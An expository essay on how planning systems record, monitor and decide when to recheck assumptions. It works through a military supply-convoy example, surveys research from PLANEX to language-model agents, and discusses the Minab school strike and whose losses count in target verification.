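The 12:30 message reports a change that happened at 07:00. If the planner overwrites "stocked" with "empty", it loses both the time of the change and the record of which value it held that morning. Database designers avoid this by recording two periods for each entry. Valid time is the period when the fact was true in the world, and transaction time is the period when the database held the entry as its current version.

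| Entry | True from | True until | Recorded | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot stocked | Friday 06:00 | unknown | Friday 06:30 | Friday 12:30 |
| Depot stocked | Friday 06:00 | Friday 07:00 | Friday 12:30 | still current |
| Depot empty | Friday 07:00 | unknown | Friday 12:30 | still current |

The valid times show which decisions need review. The depot still had fuel when a unit drew from it at 06:45, so that unit's plan needs no correction. But the plan an officer approved at 09:00 relied on the depot after it had stopped being stocked, although the database still listed it as stocked. If anyone later investigates that approval, the transaction times show that the correct information had not yet reached the database.

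### The assumptions nobody listed

The main objection to recording assumptions is that the most dangerous ones are those nobody wrote down. RAND's own work supports this objection. Dewar and colleagues looked back at a sample of nine Army assumptions and decided that only the unstated ones were arguably important. A table can make this problem worse, because four rows with working signposts may convince a commander that someone has considered everything.

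No list of a plan's assumptions can be complete, because an action in the real world has endless preconditions. Artificial intelligence researchers call this the qualification problem. For the convoy to cross, the bridge must be open, the drivers must be awake, and the river must not have changed course overnight. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners cannot know when they have found every important assumption, but reply that lists improve with repeated use, and that missing a few assumptions in one round matters less than working on the most important ones already found. Their reply is reasonable for Army doctrine, which planners revise every few years, but less reassuring for a convoy making its first trip. Later convoys on the route could still inherit the first one's table.

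Dewar's more practical suggestion is to show the list to someone else and explain that it includes only the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A newcomer may notice something too obvious for the planners to have mentioned. Dewar also recommends reviewing plans that are succeeding, because organisations forget the assumptions behind their standard procedures.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI agent security, argues that the aim should be to make critical assumptions visible rather than to capture every background belief. That is a good reason to keep a table, because the depot row is useful even if another row is missing. But it doesn't show which missing assumptions are critical. Hedging can help, since a spare day's fuel protects the convoy from some failures nobody predicted.

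### Can a language model write the list?

A language model could fill the newcomer's role by reading the plan and suggesting missing rows. But *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) reports that models don't reliably mention assumptions even when their work depends on them. The researchers asked models to build tools that predict risk for people in healthcare, child welfare and employment. One prompt told them to train the tools only on data from people who had received no treatment or intervention. This gives the right answer only under certain conditions. For example, untreated people must not differ from similar treated people in any relevant way missing from the data.

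Of the 534 responses from the initial set of models that carried out the procedure correctly, 13 (2.4%) named at least one key assumption. For a newer set of frontier models, the figure was 95 of 450 (21.1%). The share that listed every key assumption can't have been higher. Results varied widely between models. In the child-welfare task, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of 30 responses, while the other frontier models did so in 25 of 120. These were statistical tasks rather than action plans, so the percentages may not carry over to a convoy plan, but they are a good reason to ask for assumptions explicitly.

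In *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025), a model lists what it needs to know before solving a mathematical problem and labels each item as given, inferred or missing. A validator then rejects items that lack support. The labels would suit the convoy's source column, but the model is also prompted to leave out trivial statements. Leaving them out is sensible in mathematics but riskier in planning, because an assumption that seems trivial may later fail.

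*HiddenLens* (2026) looks for hidden assumptions in software requirements by starting from ambiguous words. For each word, the model writes out the assumption, the risk if the assumption is wrong, and a question to ask the customer. If the convoy's order said "deliver promptly", the method might well produce a question about how quickly. It seems less likely to find the assumption about jamming, because no word in the order suggests it.

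Agents can also write assumptions that software checks automatically. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), language-model agents write programs for environments such as the video game Seaquest. Each program contains rules in order of priority, the assumptions they rely on, and a check for each assumption. The game engine runs the checks at every step. If one fails, the engine skips the rules that rely on that assumption and uses lower-priority ones. Agents are told to consider what their actions use up, how fast things move and what stays unaffected, and that an assumption is useless if it is never contradicted in a changed game. But if an agent forgets to declare an assumption, the engine has no check for it and keeps using the rule that depends on it.

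## How does a planning system detect that an assumption has failed?

The message about the empty depot reaches the convoy's planner at 12:30, 90 minutes before the trucks leave. Whether the message stops the trucks depends on what the planning system checks it against. Some systems check only the next action, while others check the whole remaining plan or the reasons for choosing it.

### Checking the next action

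The simplest monitor tests an action's preconditions just before the action starts. Wertheim and Brafman describe two robot systems that do this. ROSPlan, which connects planning programs to robot software, checks an action's conditions before sending it to the robot, but users have to write any other monitoring themselves. The CLIPS Executive also monitors whole plans and goals, and its users can mark a fact as "sensed". When a robot skill is supposed to change such a fact, the system runs a sensing action immediately afterwards to check whether the change happened.

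Before the trucks leave, this kind of check covers the convoy's position, the bridge and satellite navigation. All three are in order, so the convoy crosses. At 15:30 the system tests "depot stocked" and finds it false, but by then the trucks are across the river and may not have enough fuel to go on or turn back.

The check also depends on the database being accurate. The CLIPS Executive tests preconditions against its own store of facts, so if the bridge collapses at 13:00 and nobody updates the entry, the crossing still passes the check.

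### Working backwards from the goal

Regression is a way to calculate everything that the rest of a plan needs from the current state. It starts with the goal and moves backwards through the actions. If a set of facts *C* must hold after an action *a*, the facts that must hold before it are

(*C* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*)

where add(*a*) is the set of facts that the action adds and pre(*a*) is its preconditions. If the action deletes any fact in *C*, the sequence cannot work from any state.

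The convoy's goal is "supplies in town". The delivery makes that true, so the delivery's four preconditions replace it. Refuelling makes "tanks full" true, so "depot stocked" replaces it. Crossing makes "convoy at depot" true, so "convoy at base" and "bridge open" replace it.

| Next step | Facts that the rest of the plan needs |
|---|---|
| Cross | convoy at base; bridge open; satellite navigation working; depot stocked; road clear |
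| Refuel | convoy at depot; depot stocked; road clear; satellite navigation working |
| Deliver | convoy at depot; tanks full; road clear; satellite navigation working |
| None left | supplies in town |

Within the model, the remaining steps reach the goal if and only if every fact in a given row holds.

The 12:30 message makes "depot stocked" false, so the top row fails while the trucks are still at base, three hours before the refuelling stop. The table also shows which news the planner can ignore. If the bridge collapses after the convoy has crossed, the plan continues because no later row includes the bridge.

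The idea dates from 1972, when Fikes, Hart and Nilsson published PLANEX, the program that carried out Shakey's plans. PLANEX kept the conditions for each step in a layout called a triangle table. Fritz and McIlraith express such conditions as regressions of the goal, so that other kinds of planner can use them. They also give a general version of the PLANEX procedure. This version starts at the bottom of the table and moves up until it finds a row that matches the current state. It then carries out that row's action, or replans if no row matches.

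This lets the convoy skip a step or repeat one. If a fuel truck has already filled the tanks when the convoy reaches the depot, the "Deliver" row matches and the convoy drives on. If thieves then drain the tanks and the depot still has fuel, the "Refuel" row matches and the convoy fills up again. Fritz and McIlraith prove that the procedure always picks the latest step from which the rest of the plan is still valid.

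The test is fast because, for a simple plan, the computer only has to look up each fact in a list. Speed mattered to Fritz and McIlraith because they had worked with teams of football-playing robots. The robots typically observed the game ten times a second and had to decide after each observation whether to replan.

Some plans leave the order of certain steps open. For example, the convoy might be free to collect mail before or after refuelling. In *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, Muise, McIlraith and Beck extend the method to such plans, so that an agent can switch to a different order during execution.

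Regression can misjudge a plan because it tests future needs against present facts. A roadblock at noon makes the plan fail the test, even though the trucks won't reach that road until after 15:30, when it may be clear again. The distant traffic jam in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* poses the same problem. The test can also pass a plan whose conditions won't last, which is more dangerous. If the river is rising and will flood the bridge at 14:30, "bridge open" is still true at 14:00, so the plan passes. Every row would also still hold if an adversary could jam satellite navigation but hadn't started yet.

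The test also applies only to the listed sequence of steps. If the drivers fill their tanks at base and the depot is empty, the top row still fails because the plan includes a refuelling stop, even though the trucks could drive past it. This false alarm does little harm, since a planner would quickly find the shorter plan.

### Watching the reasons for a choice

Regression can't detect that a valid plan is no longer the best one. It would miss the ford that engineers opened upstream, which would save the convoy two hours.

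*Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that records the facts that influenced its choices and then monitors them. The monitors cover both the chosen plan and the alternatives the planner rejected. In the paper's example, Washington is the preferred landing site for a helicopter, but the weather there isn't clear, so the planner chooses Pittsburgh. One monitor then detects fog moving into Pittsburgh, and another detects that Washington's weather has cleared, which makes the preferred site available.

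The response depends on what changed. The planner can add steps, cut steps or switch to another plan. For the convoy, the scheme would work like this:

| Change | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The depot runs out of fuel | Add a step that obtains fuel, or switch plans |
| A fuel truck fills the tanks at base | Cut the refuelling step |
| More supplies arrive, and the order is to take everything at base | Add a step that loads them, or switch plans |
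| A flood closes the bridge | Switch plans |
| Engineers open a ford that the planner had rejected as closed | Consider switching plans |

Veloso and colleagues designed the monitors for changes that happen during planning, since planning a large military operation can take days. They were still working on how the planner should decide whether to react to a change. Their planner also ignored differences in how much time or other resources actions take, so it could detect that the ford had opened but not calculate how much time using it would save.

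Fritz and McIlraith's monitor checks whether a plan is still optimal by comparing costs. It relies on A*, a search method that values each partial plan at its cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost, which must never be too high. The search ends when it has a complete plan whose value is no higher than that of any unfinished alternative. The planner then saves these alternatives, including those it found impossible, with the conditions that determine whether each is possible and what it would cost. If the world later differs from the prediction, the monitor recalculates only the values that the difference affects.

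The bridge route takes the convoy four hours, from 14:00 to 18:00. Suppose the planner also considered two other routes:

| Route | Value during planning | News | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 4 hours | none | 4 hours |
| Ford | impossible | the ford opens | 2 hours |
| Mountain road | 2 hours, plus at least 2.5 more | repairs save an hour on the first part | 1 hour, plus at least 2.5 more |

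The ford route is complete and takes two hours, so it is clearly better. The mountain road may not be. Its new value of 3.5 hours is below four, but the second part could actually take four hours, making the total five. The monitor can therefore confirm that a plan is still the best, but showing that it isn't often requires further planning. In simulated failures on standard test problems, checking was on average about 100 times faster than replanning.

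This works only if the ford is already in the planner's model. If the engineers build a crossing that the model doesn't include, the planner has no rejected alternative to monitor.

Borrajo and Veloso (2024) object in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* that Fritz and McIlraith's approach requires optimal planning, which is unrealistic for many robots. Their own program uses causal links to find steps that have become unnecessary. In one example, a robot must pick up two objects in different rooms, which takes six steps. After the first step, another agent hands it the second object. The program removes the step that would grasp this object, then the step that prepares it, then the move to its room, leaving two of the remaining five steps.

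Borrajo and Veloso report that their program outperformed one that replanned whenever the observed state differed from the expected one, although theirs carried out slightly more actions. In the largest room problem, with a 10% chance of unexpected help at each step, it needed 110 actions and the replanning program needed 103. The comparison favoured their program in the room problems, because the simulated robot discovered five new objects after every action and only the replanning program had to deal with them. Their program monitors only facts that the plan's own steps would achieve, so it would never find the ford.

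### Keeping the number of warnings down

More monitors produce more warnings, and people stop reading them if there are too many. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes how a system from the early 2000s for small US Army units dealt with this. Hundreds of soldiers and vehicles report their positions by satellite navigation, and sensors report possible enemies. The program compares these reports with the plan and alerts a human user, who decides what to do.

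The program can only do this if it can read the plan, and Army orders are mostly free text. The researchers therefore listed 62 types of mission, based largely on Army field manuals, and implemented 37 of them, each with its own tests. Even the test for a squad's location depends on the mission. If ten soldiers due at an objective by 07:00 are spread around a wide curve in the road, nobody may be near their average position. One soldier at the objective is enough to observe a valley, but an attack may need all ten.

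The program derives its monitors from the plan. It can list the preconditions that must be true at the start because no earlier step achieves them, which for the convoy would be the five facts in the table's top row. For Army plans, it searches for decision points, where enemy activity requires the commander to choose, and "named areas of interest", places the plan marks for observation. It then monitors both for enemy activity. In one test, enemy vehicles entered a decision point called DP2, and the program alerted the battalion that this triggered a prepared attack. A company's copy of the program issued no such alert because the attack was only in the battalion's plan.

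A convoy planner could make the bridge a named area of interest. The program would then report enemy vehicles near the bridge while "bridge open" was still true, a warning that regression could not give.

To limit alerts, Wilkins and colleagues distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. A report may be important but not worth an interruption if the user already knows about it or is busy with something more urgent. The program can't observe what users know, so it estimates this from the alerts they have already received. Its default settings, which users can change, include these:

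- It issues no alert about lateness until a unit is 30 seconds late, and none about position until a unit is 150 metres away from where it should be.
- It doesn't repeat the same type of alert for 90 seconds if it concerns the same enemy, or for 120 seconds if it concerns the same friendly unit.
- After 12 minutes it stops counting an earlier alert as something the user still remembers.

The program also merges related alerts about several subordinate units into one. Friendly units are often within range of each other, so it normally warns about the risk of friendly fire between two nearby units only if one has entered the area that the plan assigns to the other.

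Wilkins and colleagues tested the program with a detailed military simulator. In 90 minutes of simulated fighting, the network delivered more than 45,000 events, and a first filter passed on 13,000 of them. The battalion's user received 73 alerts, about one every 74 seconds. A company's user received 36 and a platoon's user received seven. Alerts appeared within two seconds of a new report, and users had required them within five.

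The researchers and their military experts concluded that the program had reported every important situation, and that fewer than 10% of its alerts were unnecessary. For comparison, they cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. The results are encouraging, but the developers and their advisers graded the alerts themselves, and analysed those from only one scenario. They also had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts a user would tolerate.

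The program covers only what the network can report, which is mostly time and location. It does not warn that a mission may fail because of casualties. It would alert the convoy's commander to a late truck or enemy vehicles at the bridge, but not to the empty depot.

### When the data are not a list of facts

All the monitors described so far need facts such as "depot stocked" as input. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, which describes an early planner's monitor, explicitly assumes that new information arrives in this form, and so avoids the hard problem of deriving facts from sensor data. Real information often arrives as measurements, photographs or text, and detecting a change in these requires other methods.

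A statistical drift detector compares recent measurements with older ones. Suppose an artillery plan assumes that 55% of Excalibur shells hit their targets, as the Ukrainian reports found in January 2023. The detector raises an alarm if five or fewer of the next 20 shells hit. If the hit rate is still 55%, the detector raises a false alarm only 0.6% of the time.

| True hit rate | Chance of an alarm after 20 shells |
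|---|---|
| 55% | 0.6% |
| 45% | 6% |
| 25% | 62% |
| 6% | over 99% |

The detector can catch a failure that no listed precondition covers, such as the arrival of a new jammer. But it reacts only after crews have fired 20 shells, usually misses a small decline, and can't identify the cause. It also needs someone to record where the shells land, and observers in Ukraine missed many impacts.

Image change detection compares two pictures of the same place. The software aligns them so that each point on the ground has the same position in both, then looks for differences in brightness, shape or the objects that a classifier finds. A collapsed bridge would be obvious, but shadows, snow and a different camera angle can cause false alarms. Some important changes are also invisible from above. An empty fuel tank, for example, looks much like a full one. A building's new purpose may show only in small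 details around it (a later section describes what changed at the site in Minab).

Software can also look for contradictions between sources. If a patrol reports the bridge open and drone footage shows water over its deck, at least one record is wrong or out of date. The software must compare the periods the records describe, because "depot stocked" at 06:00 and "depot empty" at 07:00 can both be true. Agreement between sources proves little if they all rely on the same report.

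A planner can also combine several kinds of change into one number. Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, do this for a simulated robot that rescues objects from fire, flood or wind. A language model writes an ordered list of objects to rescue, and the robot follows it until the situation has changed too much. The staleness score measures the difference between the situation at time *τ*, when the model made the plan, and the situation at the present time *t*:

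Stale(*t*, *τ*) = λ_T·S_T + λ_A·S_A + λ_O·S_O + λ_H·S_H

The four terms measure elapsed time, the robot's own movement, changes to objects and changes to the hazard. Each λ sets the weight of its term. If the score reaches 0.6, the program discards the plan and prompts the language model for a new one.

The object term gives more weight to valuable objects:

S_O = total weight of changed objects / total weight of all objects

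An object's weight is 1 + β·*v*, where *v* is the higher of its values at the two times and β sets how much value matters. An object counts as changed if its visibility, position or rescue status is different. Suppose β is 1 and the room contains a handbag worth 5 and two other items worth 1 each. Their weights are 6, 2 and 2, so S_O is 0.6 if just the handbag moves and 0.2 if just one of the other items does. The hazard term is the average change across the map, relative to the strongest hazard on either the old or the new map.

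The score is useful when a plan has no list of preconditions, but it measures overall change, not whether the plan still works. In a convoy version with four weights of 0.25 and four equally important places, suppose the depot runs out of fuel, the trucks haven't moved, the hazard map is the same and the time term is 0.2. One of the four places has changed, so the place term is 0.25. The score is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0 + 0.25 + 0), or about 0.11, and the program would keep a plan that cannot succeed. Later, the convoy's own progress would raise the score even if everything was going as planned.

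In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the simulated disaster continued while a model worked out its next action. The simulation ran at 30 frames per second, so the fire or flood advanced 120 frames during GPT-5's average delay of four seconds. The results below are the share of the objects' total value that each system rescued.

| System | Average share of value rescued |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.19 |
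| GPT-5, choosing each action | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5, choosing each action | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, after training on 1,000 expert examples | 0.35 |
| Planner with staleness score | 0.40 |
| Planner with staleness score and a second model that checks actions | 0.44 |

No test compares the planner with and without the score, so the results don't show how much the score contributed. The planner also used a version of GPT-3.5 trained on expert examples, so the fairest comparison is probably between 0.40 and 0.35. Much of that improvement may have come from fewer calls to the language model.

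### When nobody reports a change

All these methods need new information. If the other convoy had emptied the depot without telling anyone, a regression check would have shown the plan as valid at both 12:30 and 14:00.

Silence is evidence that nothing has changed only if somebody would probably have reported a change. Let *p* be the probability that an assumption has failed and *d* the probability that a report would have arrived if it had. If there are no false reports, the probability of failure after no report is

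*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

At the earlier rate of 1% a day, the convoy's 100-hour-old bridge report has about a 4% chance of being wrong. If engineers watch the bridge and would report 90% of closures, hearing nothing from them lowers the chance to 0.4%. If nobody is watching, *d* is zero and hearing nothing leaves the chance at 4%.

Planning programs often assume that nothing is wrong when information is missing. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) describes a common convention, the closed-world assumption, in which a state lists every true fact and anything unlisted counts as false. If nobody has entered "bridge flooded", the program assumes that the bridge isn't flooded. The staleness score has a similar flaw. Zheng and colleagues set the hazard term to zero when no hazard map is available, so a robot that loses sight of the fire gets a lower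 score and keeps its plan for longer.

Fritz and McIlraith's procedure can handle missing facts more cautiously. Given an incomplete description of the world, it continues only if the known facts prove that a row of the table holds. The depot's fuel count expired at noon. If the planner removes expired entries, "depot stocked" is no longer known, so the top row can't be proved and the convoy stays at base even without the 12:30 message.

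A system can also issue an alert when expected information doesn't arrive. The Army program from Wilkins and colleagues warns the user if a subordinate unit's location is unknown or if enemy activity expected under the plan hasn't appeared. A version for robot teams issues an alert if a robot hasn't reported for five seconds. This helped users spot hardware and network faults much sooner.

The convoy's planner could do the same by asking the depot to radio its fuel level every hour, if the information is worth the trouble. The other convoy emptied the tanks at 07:00, so the 08:00 call would have revealed the problem six hours before departure. A missed call wouldn't prove that the depot was empty, but it would give the planner a reason to check before sending the trucks.

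## When is it worth checking an assumption again?

An hourly call to the depot takes up a radio operator's time, and sending a scout to the bridge takes a vehicle and half a day. No planner can check every assumption constantly, so it needs a rule for deciding which checks are worth the time and resources.

Let *p* be the chance that an assumption has failed since the last report, *L* the loss from acting on it anyway, *R* the smaller loss if the planner discovers the failure in time to change the plan, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check that never makes a mistake, it is *pR* + *c*. The check therefore pays when

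*p*·(*L* − *R*) > *c*

Suppose the last report on the bridge is ten days old. If the bridge is closed and the convoy finds out at the river, the loss is 100. If a scout finds out before the convoy leaves, the trucks take the mountain road and the loss is 20. Sending the scout adds 5 to the loss whether or not the bridge is open. At a failure rate of 1% a day, *p* is 9.5% after ten days, so the check prevents an average loss of 7.6 and is worth making. It breaks even when *p* is 5/80, or 6.25%, which takes about 6.5 days. The 100-hour-old bridge report from the earlier example had only a 4% chance of being wrong, so with these numbers it was not worth checking again.

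The dependency table's single 5% limit is a weakness because the break-even point differs between records. A radio call to the depot might cost 0.5 instead of 5. If the losses are the same as for the bridge, the call is worth making once *p* passes 0.6%, and at 20% a day, *p* for the fuel count reaches that level in about 45 minutes. With the 5% limit, the planner checks the bridge slightly too early and the depot hours too late.

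Checking an assumption is worth nothing if the result can't change what the planner does. For example, if the scout reports back after the trucks have reached the river, *R* equals *L*, so the left side of the rule is zero.

Real checks can also be wrong. Suppose the scout notices 90% of closures but wrongly reports an open bridge as closed 10% of the time, and each needless detour costs 20. The average saving falls from 7.6 to 5.04, barely more than the scout costs. A check is also wasted if nobody records what it finds. Analysts reviewed the school in Minab several more times after one of them had noticed changes there, but nobody updated the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

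### Checking now or later

The rule covers a single check just before acting. A planner could also check earlier, when it has better alternatives, or wait for a fresher answer. Craig Boutilier works out how to make this choice in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*.

In one of his test problems, a three-step plan is worth 20 if it succeeds. Switching to the best alternative is worth 12 before the first step, 8 before the second and 4 before the third. Attempting the third step after its precondition has failed leaves the planner with 2. Checking that precondition subtracts 0.7 from the result. If the check were perfect, discovering the failure at the start would raise the result from 2 to 12, so the check would be worthwhile if the chance of failure were above 7%. Just before the third step, the discovery would raise the result only from 2 to 4, so the chance would have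 to exceed 35%. But an early check can't detect a failure that happens afterwards.

Boutilier's model needs four inputs:

- how likely each precondition is to fail, or to recover after failing
- what it costs to attempt an action whose precondition has failed
- how good the best alternative plan is at each point
- how accurate the checks are

Before each step, the planner decides which of the remaining preconditions to check and updates its probabilities with the results. It then either carries out the step or abandons the plan. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions when only the probability of each possible state of the world is known. Solving it means working backwards from the last step to find the best choice for every combination of probabilities.

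An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the number of preconditions grows. Each precondition either holds or has failed, so *n* preconditions have 2ⁿ possible states, and there are as many ways to choose which ones to check. Ten preconditions give 1,024 states, which was about the limit for the exact algorithms Boutilier had. On his 550 MHz computer, one three-step problem took 2.7 hours. He stopped another after 21 hours, with no sign that it was close to finishing.

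His approximation treats each precondition as if it were the only one that could fail. This produces *n* small problems with two states each, which the computer solves in advance. During execution, the planner checks a precondition when the solution to its small problem is to check, and abandons the plan when the solution to any of the small problems is to abandon it. With this approximation, the three-step problem that had taken 2.7 hours took about six seconds, and a 400-step plan took about four hours.

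The shortcut can underestimate the risk to the whole plan, because each precondition can look safe enough on its own even when their combined risk means the planner should give up. Boutilier's improved version works backwards from the last precondition, lowering the estimated value of continuing at each stage to account for later risks. In a five-step problem, this improved the results by nearly 11% on average when each precondition had an 80% to 90% chance of holding.

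For the three-step problem, Boutilier compared both versions with the exact solution from 1,331 starting beliefs. On average, they came within 5% of the best possible value, but in the worst cases the basic version fell short by 17% and the improved one by 14%. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, even the basic version always made the best decision. This range is the most relevant because few people start a plan they expect to fail.

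This is encouraging but thin evidence. The comparison covers one easy problem, because Boutilier couldn't solve harder ones exactly. The model also assumes that preconditions fail independently, but a single storm could close both the bridge and the road. He expects shared causes to be fairly easy to add, but leaves that for later work. The inputs may be a bigger obstacle in practice, because a convoy's staff would have to estimate failure rates and the value of alternatives that nobody has planned yet.

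He also suggests concentrating the checks just before the points where the plan becomes much harder to abandon, a simplification that needs much less computing. For the convoy, that point is the river. Trucks still at base can easily take another route, while trucks on the far side without fuel may be stuck.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

Reconsidering a plan takes time, even when getting the information doesn't, and the world keeps changing in the meantime. Researchers have studied this problem in Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette presented in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent scores points by filling holes with tiles. Holes appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, so a hole may be gone before the agent gets there, or a better one may appear nearby.

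*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version of the Tileworld simulation to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. An agent's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked. The results supported some commitment to a plan, even though a committed agent sometimes passes up a better option.

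In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent beat the least committed one at almost every rate. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank again, and was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest settings.

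Pollack explains the peak by two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has plenty of time to think, so thinking less gains it little. As the world speeds up, an agent that keeps stopping to think falls behind. But in a very fast world, the agent completes only a few tasks whatever it does, and ignoring a good new option hurts its performance more.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) later found conditions in which a cautious agent outperformed a bold one. The experiment varied planning time from zero to four time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of change of about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. As planning time increased, the cautious agent's performance fell the most, because it made a new plan before every move.

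The two studies probably differ because of the time spent thinking, which is part of *c* in the rule. Pollack's agents lost time whenever they stopped to deliberate, so they did better by sticking to their plans. When thinking takes no time, agents in a fast-changing world do better by reconsidering often. A language model that takes four seconds to choose an action, as GPT-5 did in the simulated disasters described earlier, is in the same position as Pollack's agents.

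Schut and Wooldridge's main proposal was an adaptive agent that decides when to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a point on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last deliberated, and keeps going if its target hole is closer than the result. If the average distance is 10 and two new holes are likely, it carries on towards a target four squares away but reconsiders one that is seven away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both fixed strategies at every rate of change. When planning took four steps, it scored about the same as the bold agent but needed far fewer moves.

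The researchers gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appeared, and that rate stayed constant. A convoy planner has to estimate such rates, and an adversary can change them. The result supports matching the frequency of checks to the rate of change, but a planner with a badly wrong estimate could do worse than one that checks at fixed intervals.

### Too many flags

Software can reduce the number of checks by flagging the records that most need a person's attention. Since the Minab strike, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence on targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Such a tool won't save work if it flags too many records by mistake.

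Suppose an organisation holds 1,000 records and 5% of them have become wrong. A detector catches 90% of the wrong records and mistakenly flags 10% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 45 wrong records, misses five, and flags 95 correct ones. At 20 minutes each, an analyst needs about 47 hours to check the 140 flagged records.

| Situation | Flags | Correct flags | Wrong records missed | Review time |
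|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as described | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 | 47 hours |
| Only 1% of records have become wrong | 108 | 9 (8%) | 1 | 36 hours |
| Detector wrongly flags 2% instead of 10% | 64 | 45 (70%) | 5 | 21 hours |
| No detector, so analysts review everything | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 0 | 333 hours |

Most of the flags are mistaken even though the detector is right about 90% of the time, because correct records outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Cutting false flags is the best way to reduce the workload. Raising the catch rate to 100% would find the five errors the detector now misses, but it would add five flags to review.

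A thousand records is a realistic number. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. At 20 minutes per flag, two analysts working without a break could review about 140 flags in that time. An organisation can hire more analysts, start earlier or strike fewer targets. If it does none of these, its analysts will spend less time on each flag or ignore some.

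The rule for rechecking also applies after the detector has run. A flagged record has a 32% chance of being wrong, so with the bridge's losses and costs, checking it saves about 26 on average and costs 5. An unflagged record has a 0.6% chance of being wrong, so checking it would save less than 0.5 on average. At a cost of 5, checking an unflagged record is worthwhile only if discovering an error would save more than 860. Discovering an error in a record that could lead to a strike on an occupied building may well save that much.

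### Whose losses count

Analysts who can't check every record have to rank them, and the ranking depends on what they count as a loss. Before the war with Iran, analysts reportedly updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites for later (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relaying CNN's reporting).

There are good reasons for that order. A missile launcher can move overnight, so a record of its position soon becomes unreliable, and if a strike hits the old position, the launcher can still kill American troops. A building doesn't move, and bombing the wrong one does little direct harm to the attacker. But people can turn a barracks into a clinic or a school without rebuilding it. If the chance of that is 1% a year, a ten-year-old record has the same 9.5% chance of being wrong as the ten-day-old bridge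 report.

The invented figures below show how the order can change. Savings are the harm a check would prevent if it found an error, or *L* − *R* in the rule.

| Record | Chance that it is wrong | Saving for own forces | Saving for civilians | Average saving, own forces only | Average saving, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile launcher | 60% | 50 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| Air-defence radar | 20% | 40 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
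| Barracks in a town | 10% | 2 | 500 | 0.2 | 50.2 |

If each check takes effort equivalent to a loss of 5 and only losses to the attacker's own forces count, the barracks ranks last and isn't worth checking, even with more analysts available. If civilian harm counts equally, the barracks ranks first.

How much weight to give civilian harm is a moral and legal question, but the barracks would be worth checking even if civilian harm counted for only a tenth as much as harm to the attacker's forces. The barracks would move to the top of the list only if civilian harm counted for at least about two-thirds as much.

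An organisation that measures success by the number of targets has even less reason to check, because a recheck that removes a school from the list lowers the count. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that militaries currently use AI targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

The harm an error can do also changes when someone decides to use the record. Iran's navy was historically not a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, according to a New York Times report quoted in Raw Story's *Trump goal that resulted in deadly school attack questioned as priority*. While nobody intended to attack a naval site, a mistake in its record did little harm. Once the site entered a strike plan, the same mistake could kill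 people, even if the record was only a day older. A ranking from before the war would not reflect this change, so analysts need to recalculate it whenever a record enters a plan. Existing practice partly addresses this, since intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify old target data with newer imagery (The New York Times, 2026).

Somebody also has to estimate the civilian losses. The Pentagon had teams for this. They worked with commanders to confirm that targets were military, helped draw up no-strike lists and identified areas with many civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by 90%, according to Michigan Public (2026). Without these estimates, a planner may leave the civilian column blank, and software that adds up the losses will probably treat the blank as zero.

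## Do language-model agents notice that their information is out of date?

A rule for rechecking helps only if somebody applies it. The convoy's staff can look up an expiry time in their dependency table, but a language-model agent usually has only a growing log of instructions, messages, tool results and its own reasoning. If such an agent were planning the convoy, its log might contain "depot stocked" and, two hundred lines later, a report that another unit had emptied the tanks. Both lines stay in the log, so each time the agent chooses a step, it has to work out which one is still true.

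Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, argue that this is a design weakness that more reasoning won't fix. These agents accumulate text but don't maintain a probability for each possible state of the world. Two logs with equivalent evidence can therefore lead to different actions because their wording or order differs. Software also has to cut or summarise very long logs to fit the model's limit, which can remove the dates attached to facts.

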